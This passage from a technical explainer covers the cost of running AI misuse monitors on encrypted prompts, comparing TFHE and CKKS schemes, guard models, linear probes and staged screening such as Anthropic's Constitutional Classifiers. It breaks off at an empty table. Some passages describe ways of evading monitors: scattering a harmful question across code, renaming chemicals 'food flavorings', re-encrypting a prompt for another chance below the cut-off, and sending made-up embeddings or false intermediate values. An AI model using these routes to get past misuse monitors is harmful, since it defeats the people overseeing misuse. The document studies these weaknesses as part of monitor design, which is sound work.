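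At 12.9 ms per lookup, two rounds take 25.8 ms, about a nineteenth of the time for the single wide lookup. This estimate is slightly low, as Zama measured 32.1 ms for comparing an 8-bit encrypted number with a known one on the same machine. The estimate also assumes that the score arrives in blocks. If the classifier outputs it as one wide ciphertext, the server must first split it into blocks, which takes more lookups.

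### When the server doesn't know the cut-off

So far the cut-off has been public, meaning that the server knows it, though users may not. But a business that hires an outside firm to score its prompts may want to hide the cut-off from the firm as well. The firm's server then has to compare two encrypted numbers.

The server can no longer write the cut-off into a table. Zama's compiler Concrete, which translates Python functions into TFHE programs, instead cuts the score and the cut-off into chunks. It packs each chunk of the score next to the matching chunk of the cut-off, so that a single table can compare them, and then combines the results with further lookups. With 2-bit chunks, an 8-bit comparison would take seven lookups in three rounds. Four lookups would find whether each chunk of the score is less than, equal to or greater than the matching chunk of the cut-off, two more would merge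 those four results into two, and the last would produce the flag.

The timings in Zama's version 0.6 benchmarks fit these counts fairly well.

| Width of the score | Public cut-off | Encrypted cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 bits | 32.1 ms | 48.1 ms |
| 16 bits | 51.9 ms | 68.4 ms |
| 32 bits | 70.8 ms | 83.2 ms |
| 64 bits | 89.2 ms | 102 ms |

Encrypting the cut-off adds 12 to 17 ms, about the time one lookup takes. With a public cut-off, doubling the width of the score adds about 19 ms, because the server needs roughly one more round to merge the extra blocks. Splitting the score into blocks therefore avoids the exponential growth. A confidence score like OpenAI's, with more than a dozen decimal places, would fit in a 64-bit integer, and comparing it in full would still take less than a fifth as long as one wide 8-bit lookup.

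### Current timings

Version 0.6 predates the stricter failure probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ that Zama adopted in version 1.0. Lookups on ordinary processors take about as long now as they did then, so the older comparison times are still a reasonable guide. Graphics processors (GPUs) have changed comparison times more.

Latency is how long one operation takes from start to finish, and throughput is how many operations the machine completes per second. *Sub Millisecond TFHE Bootstrapping on GPU* (Alves, Barbakadze and colleagues) reduces latency with multi-bit bootstrapping, which processes several key bits at once and so gives the GPU more work in parallel. Zama's *Reaching 1,000 confidential ERC-7984 transfers per second on GPU*, written for version 1.7 of the library, targets throughput instead, keeping the ordinary sequential method and speeding up the polynomial multiplication inside each lookup.

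The table compares their results with a figure from Gardrat and colleagues for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. All the lookups are on 4-bit values. The last two columns are estimates for the 8-bit example with a public cut-off, assuming two rounds and three lookups per score.

| Hardware and source | Latency of one lookup | Lookups per second | Time per score | Scores per second |
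| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD processor, 192 cores (Alves and colleagues) | 12.3 ms | 8,477 | 25 ms | 2,800 |
| One Nvidia H100 GPU, multi-bit (Alves and colleagues) | 0.96 ms | 24,170 | 1.9 ms | 8,100 |
| Eight H100 GPUs, sequential, version 1.7 (Zama) | 3.94 ms | 383,200 | 7.9 ms | 128,000 |
| AMD Alveo V80 FPGA (Gardrat and colleagues) | 0.6 ms | – | 1.2 ms | – |

Version 1.7 handles about twice as many lookups per GPU as the multi-bit method, but each one takes four times as long. The multi-bit method is therefore better suited to a monitor that blocks answers in real time, and version 1.7 to reviewing a day's prompts overnight. A million prompts need three million lookups, which would take the eight GPUs about 8 seconds.

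The FPGA has the fastest single lookup, but Gardrat and colleagues report that it takes 122 ms to multiply two 64-bit numbers, against 32.8 ms on eight GPUs, which can run many more lookups at once. The FPGA processes lookups in batches, and Zama's *Programmable bootstrapping* notes that the largest batches give the best throughput but not the lowest latency.

Zama also timed 64-bit comparisons in version 1.7. On eight H100s, a comparison takes 21.9 ms and the machine completes 1,984 per second, compared with 25.5 ms and 960 per second in version 1.6. The 21.9 ms latency equals five or six lookups in a row. This roughly matches the expected six rounds of lookups, since comparing 32 pairs of blocks would take one round and combining the results two at a time would take five more.

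Zama's *Integer* benchmarks for CPUs use blocks with 2 message bits and 2 carry bits, and a failure probability of 2⁻¹²⁸. Its current GPU and FPGA benchmarks use the same block size and failure probability.

### Errors near the cut-off

With these settings, the comparison itself is practically never wrong. If the encrypted score is 179 and the cut-off is 180, the flag will be 0. Errors come from converting the classifier's output to a small whole number.

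Suppose the classifier's confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the server multiplies it by 255 and rounds. A cut-off of 180 then corresponds to a confidence of 179.5/255, or about 0.704. A provider can't set the cut-off at exactly 0.705, so prompts that score between 0.704 and 0.705 will get the wrong flag. For the invented classifier in the first section's table, 163 of 10,000 prompts scored between 0.5 and 0.7. If these were evenly spread, an error of half a step in the cut-off would affect one or two prompts with an 8-bit score and about 27 with a 4-bit score. The provider can avoid some of these errors by choosing a cut-off that the rounded scale offers.

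A provider may also accept occasional errors in the lookup. Kluczniak and Schild describe an approximate mode that handles 11-bit values instead of 7-bit ones, but noise sometimes corrupts the lowest bits. This would be a problem for most tables, but it matters less for a staircase table, which sorts scores into buckets. Reading 150 as 151 gives the same bucket, and only scores next to a cut-off are at risk of landing in the wrong one.

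With Optalysys's 2,048 slots, a provider could in principle look up an 8-bit score in one go, for the price of a 4-bit lookup. Drift alone would then produce these errors at a cut-off of 180:

| Score | Chance of the wrong flag |
| --- | --- |
| 180 | about 25% |
| 181 | about 2% |
| 182 | about 0.04% |
| 183 | about 0.0001% |

This is a small loss for catching misuse, since the difference between a score of 180 and one of 181 rarely means much. But the drift depends on the random numbers in the ciphertext, so a user who encrypts the same prompt again gets another chance to score below the cut-off. Wrong results can also leak information about the secret key, so Kluczniak and Schild don't claim their strongest security guarantee for the approximate mode without extra countermeasures.

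Zama's Concrete falls between the two extremes. By default, it allows about one wrong result in 100,000 runs of a whole program, and developers can accept a higher error rate to make the program run faster.

### Comparing in CKKS

In CKKS, the server has to build the comparison from additions and multiplications. It subtracts the cut-off from the score, scales the difference to lie between −1 and 1, and approximates the difference's sign, which is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. It then adds 1 and halves the result to get the flag.

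The sign function jumps at zero, so a single smooth polynomial would need a very high degree to approximate it. Programs instead apply low-degree polynomials repeatedly. *Privacy-Preserving High-Resolution Image Gradient Computation Based on Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) gives a common form, f ∘ … ∘ f ∘ g ∘ … ∘ g, which applies g several times and then f several times. The g steps quickly push small differences away from zero, and the f steps then bring them close to 1 or −1.

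The simplest choice uses only f(x) = (3x − x³)/2. This polynomial leaves −1, 0 and 1 unchanged and moves every other value between −1 and 1 away from zero.

| Difference between score and cut-off | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds | Flag after 8 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.051 | 0.252 | 0.63 |
| 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.53 |

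Near zero, x³ is negligible and each round multiplies the difference by only about 1.5. A difference of 0.002, roughly half a step of an 8-bit score, takes 18 rounds to get above 0.999. Each round needs two multiplications in sequence, so the total depth is 36, and the server would probably have to bootstrap before finishing. A steeper g reduces the number of rounds, but at a difference of exactly zero, the approximation stays at zero however many rounds the server runs.

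Published error bounds don't cover scores close to the cut-off. *Encrypted Fixed-Point Multiplication in Quasilinear Complexity* (2026) states that depth proportional to log q is enough to reduce the error to 2⁻q, but only for inputs with absolute value between ½ and 3/2. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) bounds the approximation error below ε for inputs more than δ away from zero. Raising the polynomial's degree shrinks both ε and δ but requires more depth.

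Near the cut-off, a TFHE lookup may return the wrong bit, while CKKS returns a fraction such as 0.63. Whoever decrypts that fraction can infer that the score was only just above the cut-off, and later calculations that expect a 0 or a 1 will carry the error forward.

Even so, CKKS can be good enough. About 16 of the 10,000 prompts in the invented example would score within 0.01 of a cut-off of 0.6, and these are the prompts whose classification is least certain anyway. CKKS can also compare thousands of packed scores with the computation needed for one, which suits a provider that checks prompts in bulk.

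### Switching between the schemes

A provider can run the classifier in CKKS and convert the encrypted score to TFHE for the cut-off. The server first rearranges the CKKS ciphertext so that the score becomes one coefficient of a polynomial, then extracts that coefficient as a small, separate ciphertext. It uses an additional evaluation key to switch this ciphertext to the TFHE key, then applies the lookup table for the cut-off.

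Converting between encryption schemes has a reputation for being slow. Yudha, Xue and colleagues (2024) report in *BoostCom* that switching between TFHE and either CKKS or BGV has over 70 times the latency of staying in BGV, a scheme for exact arithmetic on packed whole numbers. They prefer to do the comparisons in BGV, although a single comparison there can take orders of magnitude longer than a multiplication. By using GPUs, they made whole programs run about 11 times faster on average than on a 16-core processor.

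The figure of 70 probably matters less for a misuse monitor than for the programs Yudha and colleagues tested, which include sorting and neural networks. These programs compare large batches of numbers and often use the results in further calculations. A monitor converts one score per prompt, at the end, and never has to convert the flag back.

The converted score is still approximate, because it keeps the small errors of CKKS and the lookup adds drift. If the server spreads scores from 0 to 1 over the 2,048 slots of Optalysys's example, a drift of 6 slots shifts the score by about 0.003. For a score that differs from the cut-off by 0.01, eight rounds of the simple CKKS polynomial gave a flag of 0.63. At the same difference, drift would make a single TFHE lookup wrong about once in 4,000 tries.

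## The cost of scoring an encrypted prompt

Comparing an encrypted score with a cut-off takes a few lookups, which current hardware can do in milliseconds. Computing the score can take from zero to several billion lookups, depending on the classifier.

The server knows the classifier's weights in readable form, so it can multiply encrypted inputs by them and add up the results without a lookup. This is the linear part of a classifier, and it is comparatively cheap. Everything else needs lookups under TFHE: activation functions, the comparisons inside decision trees, and products of two encrypted numbers. TFHE has no native way to multiply two encrypted fractions, as Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROSETTA*, which presents a system that combines TFHE with CKKS. But the server can get a product from the identity

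xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

The product xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. Addition and subtraction are linear, and each square takes one table lookup, so each product takes two lookups.

### Turning words into encrypted numbers

Before a language model can process a text, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The splits depend on the letters, which the server can't read, so the user's device tokenises the prompt before encrypting it. This takes very little computation.

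The next step, replacing each token number with an embedding, is harder. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the token, and the model takes it from a table with one row per token. The server can fetch the row from memory when the text is readable, but when the token number is encrypted, it can't identify the row and has to do a calculation that involves the whole table, as Cheon, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Private Embedding Lookup with Encrypted Compact Queries under Fully Homomorphic Encryption*. The table has about 30,000 rows for BERT and 50,000 for GPT-2, two early language models. A single TFHE lookup has only a few thousand slots, so it can't hold that many rows.

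There are three ways to handle the embeddings:

- The user's device looks up the embedding and encrypts it. This spares the server the work, but every user needs a copy of the table, which can run to gigabytes, and the provider gives away part of its classifier. A hostile user could also send a made-up embedding that matches no real word and lowers the score.
- The device encrypts a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. The server multiplies each row of the table by the matching entry and adds up the results, which is entirely linear. The drawback is the size of the upload.
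- The device encrypts only the token number, and the server works out the list of zeros and a one by testing the number against every row. The upload is small, but the tests are expensive.

Cheon and colleagues speed up the third method under CKKS. Their server computes the powers 1, x, x², and so on of an encrypted value x that stands for the token, instead of building the list of zeros and a one. Different tokens give linearly independent lists of powers, so a fixed matrix can convert any of these lists into the right embedding. The server computes this matrix from the embedding table in advance. In their tests, this made the lookup up to 78 times faster.

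Under TFHE, the upload can be very large, because each encrypted number takes up about 5 kilobytes. Each embedding in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, contains 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, would therefore take about 2.6 gigabytes if the user's device encrypted the embeddings, and 19 gigabytes if it encrypted lists for a 30,000-token vocabulary. All but one of the numbers in a fresh ciphertext are random, so the device can replace them with the short seed that generated them. This shrinks either upload by a factor of about 630, to about 4 megabytes for the embeddings or 31 megabytes for the lists.

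### Weighted word counts

The simplest text classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in the prompt. Suppose "untraceable" has a weight of 6, "poison" 5, "recipe" 1 and "cake" −4, every other word has a weight of 0, and the cut-off is 11.

| Prompt | Score | Flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A recipe for an untraceable poison | 12 | 1 |
| Which Agatha Christie novel has an untraceable poison? | 11 | 1 |
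| Something to put in his tea that doctors won't find | 0 | 0 |

The classifier correctly flags the first prompt, wrongly flags the second, and misses the third. Word counts work well when the misuse has its own vocabulary, as spam does, but badly when the meaning depends on context or the user avoids the obvious words.

If the user's device sends encrypted word counts, the server can compute this score without lookups, provided the total fits in one ciphertext. Comparing the score with the cut-off then takes more computation than computing the score. Logistic regression, a common version of this method, also converts the sum into a confidence between 0 and 1 using an S-shaped curve. A monitor can skip this step because a higher sum always gives a higher confidence. For a confidence cut-off of 0.7, the server can compare the sum with ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

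The systems of this kind that have been measured use CKKS. In *PrivFT*, Al Badawi, Hoang and colleagues (2019) ran fastText, a classifier that averages the embeddings of a text's words and applies a linear layer to the average. Classifying each text took less than 0.66 seconds on graphics processors, with no loss of accuracy. Cheon and colleagues trained a similar classifier to recognise spam in the Enron-Spam email collection. They merged the linear layer into the embedding table, so that each row holds a word's contribution to the score instead of its full embedding. This turns fastText back into a weighted word count. The classifier labelled 98.87% of test emails correctly and took 0.083 seconds per email.

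That time is an average over 256 emails that the server processes together. A whole batch takes about 21 seconds, which is the relevant delay if the monitor has to block an answer.

Secure multi-party computation, like encryption, can keep a text hidden while a simple classifier scores it. Reich, Todoki and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Classification of Personal Text Messages with Secure Multi-Party Computation*, use it to detect hate speech against women and immigrants with logistic regression and groups of decision trees. They report no loss of accuracy, but the method needs the user's device and the server to stay online throughout.

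### Trees and small networks

A small neural network or a set of decision trees can respond to combinations of words. For example, it could flag a prompt that contains "untraceable" and "poison" but not "novel", a rule that a weighted sum can only approximate. Each neuron needs a lookup for its activation function, and a tree needs one for every comparison. Designers quantise the numbers, rounding them to a few bits, to keep each lookup table small.

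Hugging Face's *Sentiment Analysis on Encrypted Data with Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) describes a TFHE classifier that sorts tweets about airlines into positive, neutral and negative. The classifier was built with Zama's machine-learning library, Concrete ML, and uses decision trees that each make one comparison on numbers rounded to 3 bits. It took 4.4 seconds per tweet on a 16-core processor and was right 85% of the time. Always answering "negative" would have been right about 63% of the time.

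Most of the language processing in this system happens without encryption. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, turns the tweet into 768 numbers on the user's machine, and the server runs only the trees on encrypted data. This suits a user who wants the answer, but in a misuse monitor the person under suspicion would be running the most important step.

Better software could reduce the time. *Energy Consumption of TLS, Searchable Encryption and Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) found a large energy overhead for Concrete ML's encrypted classifiers, but it also cites an encrypted version of the same type of tree model that is 100 times as efficient. Developers also no longer have to build such models by hand, because Google's HEIR compiler converts ordinary programs into ones that run on encrypted data. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler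 project* (Kun, 2026) reports that the compiler can handle four small pre-trained models.

Another approach is to design the network around TFHE from the start. *EI-DDLGN*, by Yassin, Sayed and Taha (2026), does this with logic-gate networks, which have no weights once trained. Each neuron takes two bits and applies one of the 16 logic functions of two bits, such as AND or OR. During training, each neuron holds a weighted mixture of all 16 functions, so it can be adjusted gradually. Afterwards, it keeps only the function with the highest weight. Each class has its own group of output neurons, and the network picks the class whose group outputs the most ones.

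Ten of the 16 functions need a lookup. The other six, which copy an input, negate it or always give the same output, take almost no computation. The server can also simplify a gate if one of its inputs is the same for every possible user, and the simplified gate often needs no lookup. This removed an average of 4% to 14% of lookups, depending on the dataset.

Yassin and colleagues tested the networks on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and on phishing websites, which the network recognises from 30 features of each site. They give running times for the digits on a 10-core desktop. The lookup counts in the table follow from their figures.

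| Network | Gates | Lookups per digit | Accuracy on digits | Time per digit | Accuracy on phishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 8,000 | 4,900 | 91.55% | 6.58 s | 92.40% |
| Medium | 24,000 | 14,500 | 95.87% | 19.33 s | 93.93% |
| Large | 48,000 | 25,600 | 97.20% | 34.14 s | 95.23% |

All three networks took about 1.3 milliseconds per lookup, so the number of lookups almost completely determines the running time. At the same rate, the large phishing network, which needs about 20,100 lookups, would take about 27 seconds per website. Ordinary quantised networks took between 88 and 208 seconds per digit on the same computer and never exceeded 92.6% accuracy. They compute sums that logic gates avoid, and these sums grow to 6 or 7 bits, sometimes 8, which makes each lookup slow.

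The phishing test is the closest of these to misuse detection, but its input is a list of 30 features, each with three possible values. A system that scores free text first has to extract features from it, either on the user's device or with a much larger encrypted model.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers inside a language model partway through its calculation. In Llama 3.1 8B, each token has 4,096 such numbers after every layer. The probe's designer trains the weights on examples of misuse and harmless text. Because the model has already combined information from the whole prompt when the probe is applied, the probe can in principle detect a request for poison that never uses the word "poison".

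The probe is as simple as a word count, and it is easy to compute in CKKS. The server multiplies the packed numbers by the packed weights in one operation. It then adds the resulting ciphertext to a copy of itself shifted by 2,048 places, adds that result to a copy of itself shifted by 1,024, and so on, completing the sum in 12 steps. A sum of this length is harder to compute in TFHE. With 4-bit inputs and 4-bit weights, the total can need about 20 bits, so the server would need many lookups to split up the sum and handle the carries.

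*Privacy-Preserving Text Classification on BERT Embeddings with Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) uses a similar design, applying logistic regression to BERT embeddings encrypted under CKKS. Its test data include about 19,600 tweets, labelled by whether they express racist or sexist views, and 1,956 YouTube comments from a spam collection.

If a provider already runs its chatbot on encrypted prompts, the internal numbers the probe needs are already available in encrypted form, and the probe adds 4,096 multiplications to a calculation with billions. Otherwise, the provider would have to run a language model under encryption just to feed the probe, which takes nearly as much computation as running a full guard model.

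### A guard model under TFHE

A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It can consider context, follow a written policy and detect many kinds of misuse, but it uses every kind of calculation that is difficult to do in TFHE.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each of which applies an activation function to 14,336 values per token. With one lookup per value, that makes 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 lookups per token, or about 59 million for a 128-token prompt. If each lookup took 1 millisecond and they ran one after another, they would take just over 16 hours.

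A server can process all 1.8 million activations in a layer (14,336 for each of 128 tokens) in parallel, because they don't depend on each other. The eight-GPU machine in Zama's tests completed 383,200 lookups per second, which would bring the 16 hours down to about two and a half minutes.

But activations are a small part of the total. The table also includes the other non-linear steps, counting two lookups for each product of encrypted numbers.

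| Step | What the server computes | Lookups for 128 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation function | 14,336 values per token and layer | 59 million |
| Gating | The product of each activation and a second encrypted value | 117 million |
| Normalisation | Squares and rescales 4,096 values per token, twice per layer | 101 million |
| Softmax | Turns scores for pairs of tokens into proportions | 25 million |
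| Attention products | 8,192 products for each pair of tokens in each layer | 4,329 million |

In attention, a language model relates each token to itself and to the ones before it, which makes 8,256 pairs for a 128-token prompt. For each pair, the server does 4,096 multiplications of encrypted numbers to calculate how relevant the earlier token is to the later one, then 4,096 more to pass on the earlier token's information. These multiplications are a minor part of the work on unencrypted text, but they account for more than nine-tenths of the lookups under TFHE.

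The total is about 4.6 billion lookups, which would take the eight GPUs 3.4 hours. Even a method that needed only one lookup per product would require more than 2 billion. The number of token pairs grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a prompt of 1,280 tokens would need about 100 times as many attention products.

Even 3.4 hours is optimistic, for three reasons:

- It assumes that 4 bits are enough for every value. An 8-bit lookup took 38 times as long as a 4-bit one in Zama's older benchmarks, and some values in a language model are far larger than the rest, so 4 bits would probably ruin the scores.
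- It leaves out the lookups that long sums need. Each neuron adds up at least 4,096 terms, and a 4-bit ciphertext overflows after a handful.
- It treats the linear part as free. The model does about a trillion multiplications by known weights for a 128-token prompt, and under TFHE each one acts on a ciphertext of several hundred numbers or more.

Faster chips may help. Zama's older *Homomorphic Encryption and LLM* forecast that the first dedicated TFHE accelerators would arrive in 2025 with a 1,000-fold speed-up, and that a second generation would be up to 10,000 times faster. Progress has been slower so far. The fastest chip in the previous section runs a single lookup only about 20 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

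### Why encrypted language models use CKKS

CKKS avoids most of this computation by packing many numbers into each ciphertext. With 32,768 numbers per ciphertext, the 59 million activations fit in 1,792 ciphertexts. The server replaces the activation function with a polynomial and evaluates it on all the numbers in a ciphertext at once. With perfect packing, the attention products would take about 66,000 ciphertext multiplications, compared with 4.3 billion lookups. CKKS also works with fractions directly, so the server doesn't have to round every value to fit in a few bits.

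CKKS is the dominant scheme for running transformers under encryption, according to *Terrazzo* by Shokri and Tsoutsos (2026), but it has no native operation for matrix multiplication. The server has to build each matrix product from slot-by-slot multiplications and shifts, and Shokri and Tsoutsos find that this accounts for most of the computation.

Very large values also increase the amount of computation. A polynomial approximates an activation function only over a limited range, and a wider range needs a higher-degree polynomial, which uses up more levels and requires more bootstrapping. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) reduce these outliers without retraining the model. They put a few extra tokens before the prompt, which makes later values less extreme, and rotate the model's internal coordinates so that one very large value becomes many moderate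 ones.

Park and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B, an older Llama model, on prompts of 4,096 tokens. They encrypted only the last 128 tokens and left the other 3,968 readable to the server, which takes much less computation. This suits a guard model especially well because the provider writes the long policy defining misuse, so only the user's text at the end needs encryption. On eight RTX 4090 graphics cards, processing the prompt took 85 seconds and generating each output token took 33 seconds. A guard model of this size that outputs a single token could therefore classify a prompt in one and a half to two minutes.

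TFHE can still help with individual steps. Yu and colleagues timed a softmax over 1,024 values, which has two non-linear parts. The first takes the exponential of each value, and the second divides 1 by the sum of the results.

| Exponentials | Division | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKKS | CKKS | 44.1 s |
| TFHE | TFHE | 57.9 s |
| CKKS | TFHE | 22.2 s |

CKKS packs the 1,024 exponentials together but needs many rounds to divide by their sum accurately, because the sum can vary widely. TFHE is faster for the division, since the sum is a single number. But an ordinary TFHE lookup table with 2,048 entries gives only 11 bits of precision, which is too little here. In Yu and colleagues' tests, an earlier system that used single TFHE lookups for every non-linear step more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Their own system splits the table into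 segments, with more entries where the function changes quickly. This gives 12 to 19 bits of precision and raises perplexity by only 1.4%.

They compared their system with Cachemir, which runs language models entirely in CKKS, and found it 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast. The speedup applies to generating an answer, when the model processes one token at a time and much of a CKKS ciphertext can stay empty. Non-linear steps account for more than 70% of Cachemir's running time at this stage. A guard model spends nearly all its time processing the prompt, which has many tokens to pack together, so a mixture of schemes would probably help it less.

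Some systems avoid approximating the non-linear steps by having the user's machine compute them. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) tests this with a small transformer that classifies DNA sequences. The server does the linear algebra under CKKS. At each non-linear step, the user's machine decrypts the intermediate values, applies the exact function and encrypts the results again. One 103-token input took 6,683 seconds, nearly two hours, on one GPU and got the same label as it did from the unencrypted model. Encryption started after the token lookup, and the paper leaves the problem of doing that lookup under encryption unsolved.

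This would be a poor design for a misuse monitor. The user sees every intermediate value, and Galanopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the model easy to reconstruct. A user who wanted to evade the classifier could also return false values at any step.

### Bel-0

Bel-0, the encrypted chatbot that Belfort opened to the public in November 2026, is the fastest encrypted language model so far. It runs Llama 3.1 8B with its original weights under CKKS, with a stated 128-bit security level, according to *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* by Faisal (2026). All 32 layers and the choice of each next token run on encrypted data, so the user's device never has to decrypt intermediate results.

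The preview uses eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, says it starts answering within five seconds and then produces about two tokens per second. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives the speed as 1.7 tokens per second. A prompt can have up to 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together can have up to 513. Each conversation has one prompt and one answer, and the system serves one user at a time.

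The table compares these company figures with those of Park and colleagues and with the times they quote for an earlier system by Jayashankar and colleagues.

| System | Model | Encrypted tokens in the prompt | Hardware | Time to process the prompt | Time per further token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 8 H100 | 295 s | – |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 8 B200 | 134 s | – |
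| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 128, after 3,968 readable ones | 8 RTX 4090 | 85 s | 33 s |
| Belfort | Llama 3.1 8B | up to 128 | 8 B200 | under 5 s | 0.6 s |

On the same type and number of GPUs, Bel-0 starts answering in less than 1/25 of the time the earlier system took to process its prompt. It is also over 2,000 times faster than the 3.4 hours estimated for TFHE, although that estimate is for older GPUs. Belfort recommends Bel-0 for jobs such as classifying documents, where delay matters less than privacy.

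Le Fil IA's *Belfort Labs dévoile Bel-0, un prototype de chatbot chiffré* (2026) reports WIRED's finding that Bel-0 costs Belfort more than 600 times as much as a conventional language model. It is also about 70 times slower, producing two words per second instead of 140, and some of the answers it gave WIRED's reporter were partly or completely wrong. Bel-0 is expensive partly because it serves one user at a time. Belfort estimates that it could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about $360 per million tokens, if several users shared a B200. It plans to offer this in 2027, and it aims to use dedicated hardware to make encrypted models cheaper than running a model in-house by 2029.

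A request adds only about 0.5 megabytes of network traffic, nearly all of it the encrypted prompt. If the server streams back a 100-token answer, the total rises to 1.4 megabytes. Each secret key also requires about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys. Uploading them once would take an hour at 100 megabits per second, and a provider with a million users would have to store 45 petabytes. TFHE has a clear advantage here, since its early versions needed a bootstrapping key of only 16 to 24 megabytes.

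To avoid storing many sets of keys, Belfort gave all users of the preview the same secret key and published the seed that generates it. Belfort and anyone else who intercepts a ciphertext can therefore decrypt it, and the company warns people to use the preview only with test data. The encryption scheme doesn't require a shared key. Belfort says testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys, and that future versions will create a separate key on each user's device.

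If a guard model ran at Bel-0's speed and took five seconds per prompt, one eight-GPU machine could score about 17,000 prompts a day. A provider with a million short prompts a day would need 58 of these machines, or 464 GPUs. Under TFHE, eight GPUs could compare the million scores with a cut-off in about 8 seconds.

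## Multi-stage monitors and running counts when the server cannot branch

A provider that can read its users' prompts can screen them all with a classifier that needs little compute, then run a more compute-intensive guard model only on the small share that looks suspicious. When the prompts are encrypted, the server can't tell which ones the classifier flagged, so it can't limit the guard model to those.

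### Computing every branch

An ordinary program can branch: if a score reaches the cut-off it does one thing, and otherwise it does another. When the score is encrypted, the flag is too, so the server has nothing to act on. It has to compute both outcomes, A and B, and combine them in the same way as it combines two tables inside an encrypted lookup:

result = B + flag × (A − B)

An encrypted true-or-false value can't control an ordinary if statement, so Zama provides an operation called select, which returns A if the encrypted flag is 1 and B if it is 0. In TFHE, the server can pack the flag next to each block of A and use a lookup table that keeps the block if the flag is 1 and returns 0 otherwise. It does the same for B with a table that keeps the block if the flag is 0, then adds the results. For 8-bit numbers stored in four blocks, this takes eight lookups in a single round.

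Selecting between A and B takes little computation, but computing both may take a lot. *HECO* (2022), which presents a compiler for FHE programs, notes that evaluating all branches can slow a program down significantly. *A General Purpose Transpiler for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2021) explains that loops must run a fixed number of times and that leaving a function early saves no computation. The client also has to pad its input to a fixed maximum length to hide the real length. A monitor built for 128 tokens therefore does as much computation on a padded 40-token prompt as on a full one.

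Code that only helps a program stop early is pointless when the server cannot branch. *A Practical Exercise in Adapting SIFT Using FHE Primitives* (2024) describes leaving out a very large part of an image-analysis algorithm for this reason when converting it to FHE.

The restriction also keeps the data private. *Secure numerical simulations using fully homomorphic encryption* (2024) points out that a server able to see the results of comparisons could find an encrypted number by bisection. It could find an exact 8-bit score in eight comparisons, first checking whether the score is at least 128, then whether it is at least 64 or 192, depending on the first result, and so on.

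### A cheap screen before an expensive classifier

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces staged screening to a 2001 system for finding objects in images. That system's first layer used little compute and rejected most candidates.

Anthropic's version is the best documented for misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic developed it while defending Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier system checked prompts and answers separately, and attackers got past it by scattering a harmful question across code or by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings". The researchers replaced the prompt classifier with one that reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still generating. This halved the rate at which testers found serious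 weaknesses, but it cost 50% more to run than the earlier system.

They then put a smaller classifier in front, about a third of the size of the main one, which passed on about 10% of traffic. In the final version, a linear probe on Claude's internal numbers does the screening:

1. The probe scores every exchange as Claude generates the answer.
2. If the probe's score reaches a cut-off, the server also runs a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model.
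3. The final score of an escalated exchange is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that running a probe on every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a month-long test of the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's first published system. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of the single large classifier and added roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model. Over about 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no jailbreak that worked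 on all the target questions.

Anthropic has since extended the design to cyberattacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June, describes the same two stages, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* also reports them for Claude Opus 5. When the monitor flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model usually answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

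That fallback is a branch, so an encrypted service would have to run both models on every request and select one of the answers. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Opus 5, its fallback for biology since August, costs half as much. At those prices, running both would cost 50% more per request than running Fable 5 alone, before counting the cost of encryption.

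### What the encrypted version costs

Suppose the first stage takes 1 unit of compute per prompt, the second takes 10, and 5% of prompts need the second stage. On readable text, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 units per prompt. On encrypted text, the second stage has to run on every prompt, so the average is 1 + 10 = 11 units.

The table gives the same calculation for Anthropic's two designs, on the assumption that the probe adds no compute and that escalated exchanges are of average length.

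| Monitor | First stage | Second stage | Share escalated | Readable text | Encrypted text | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
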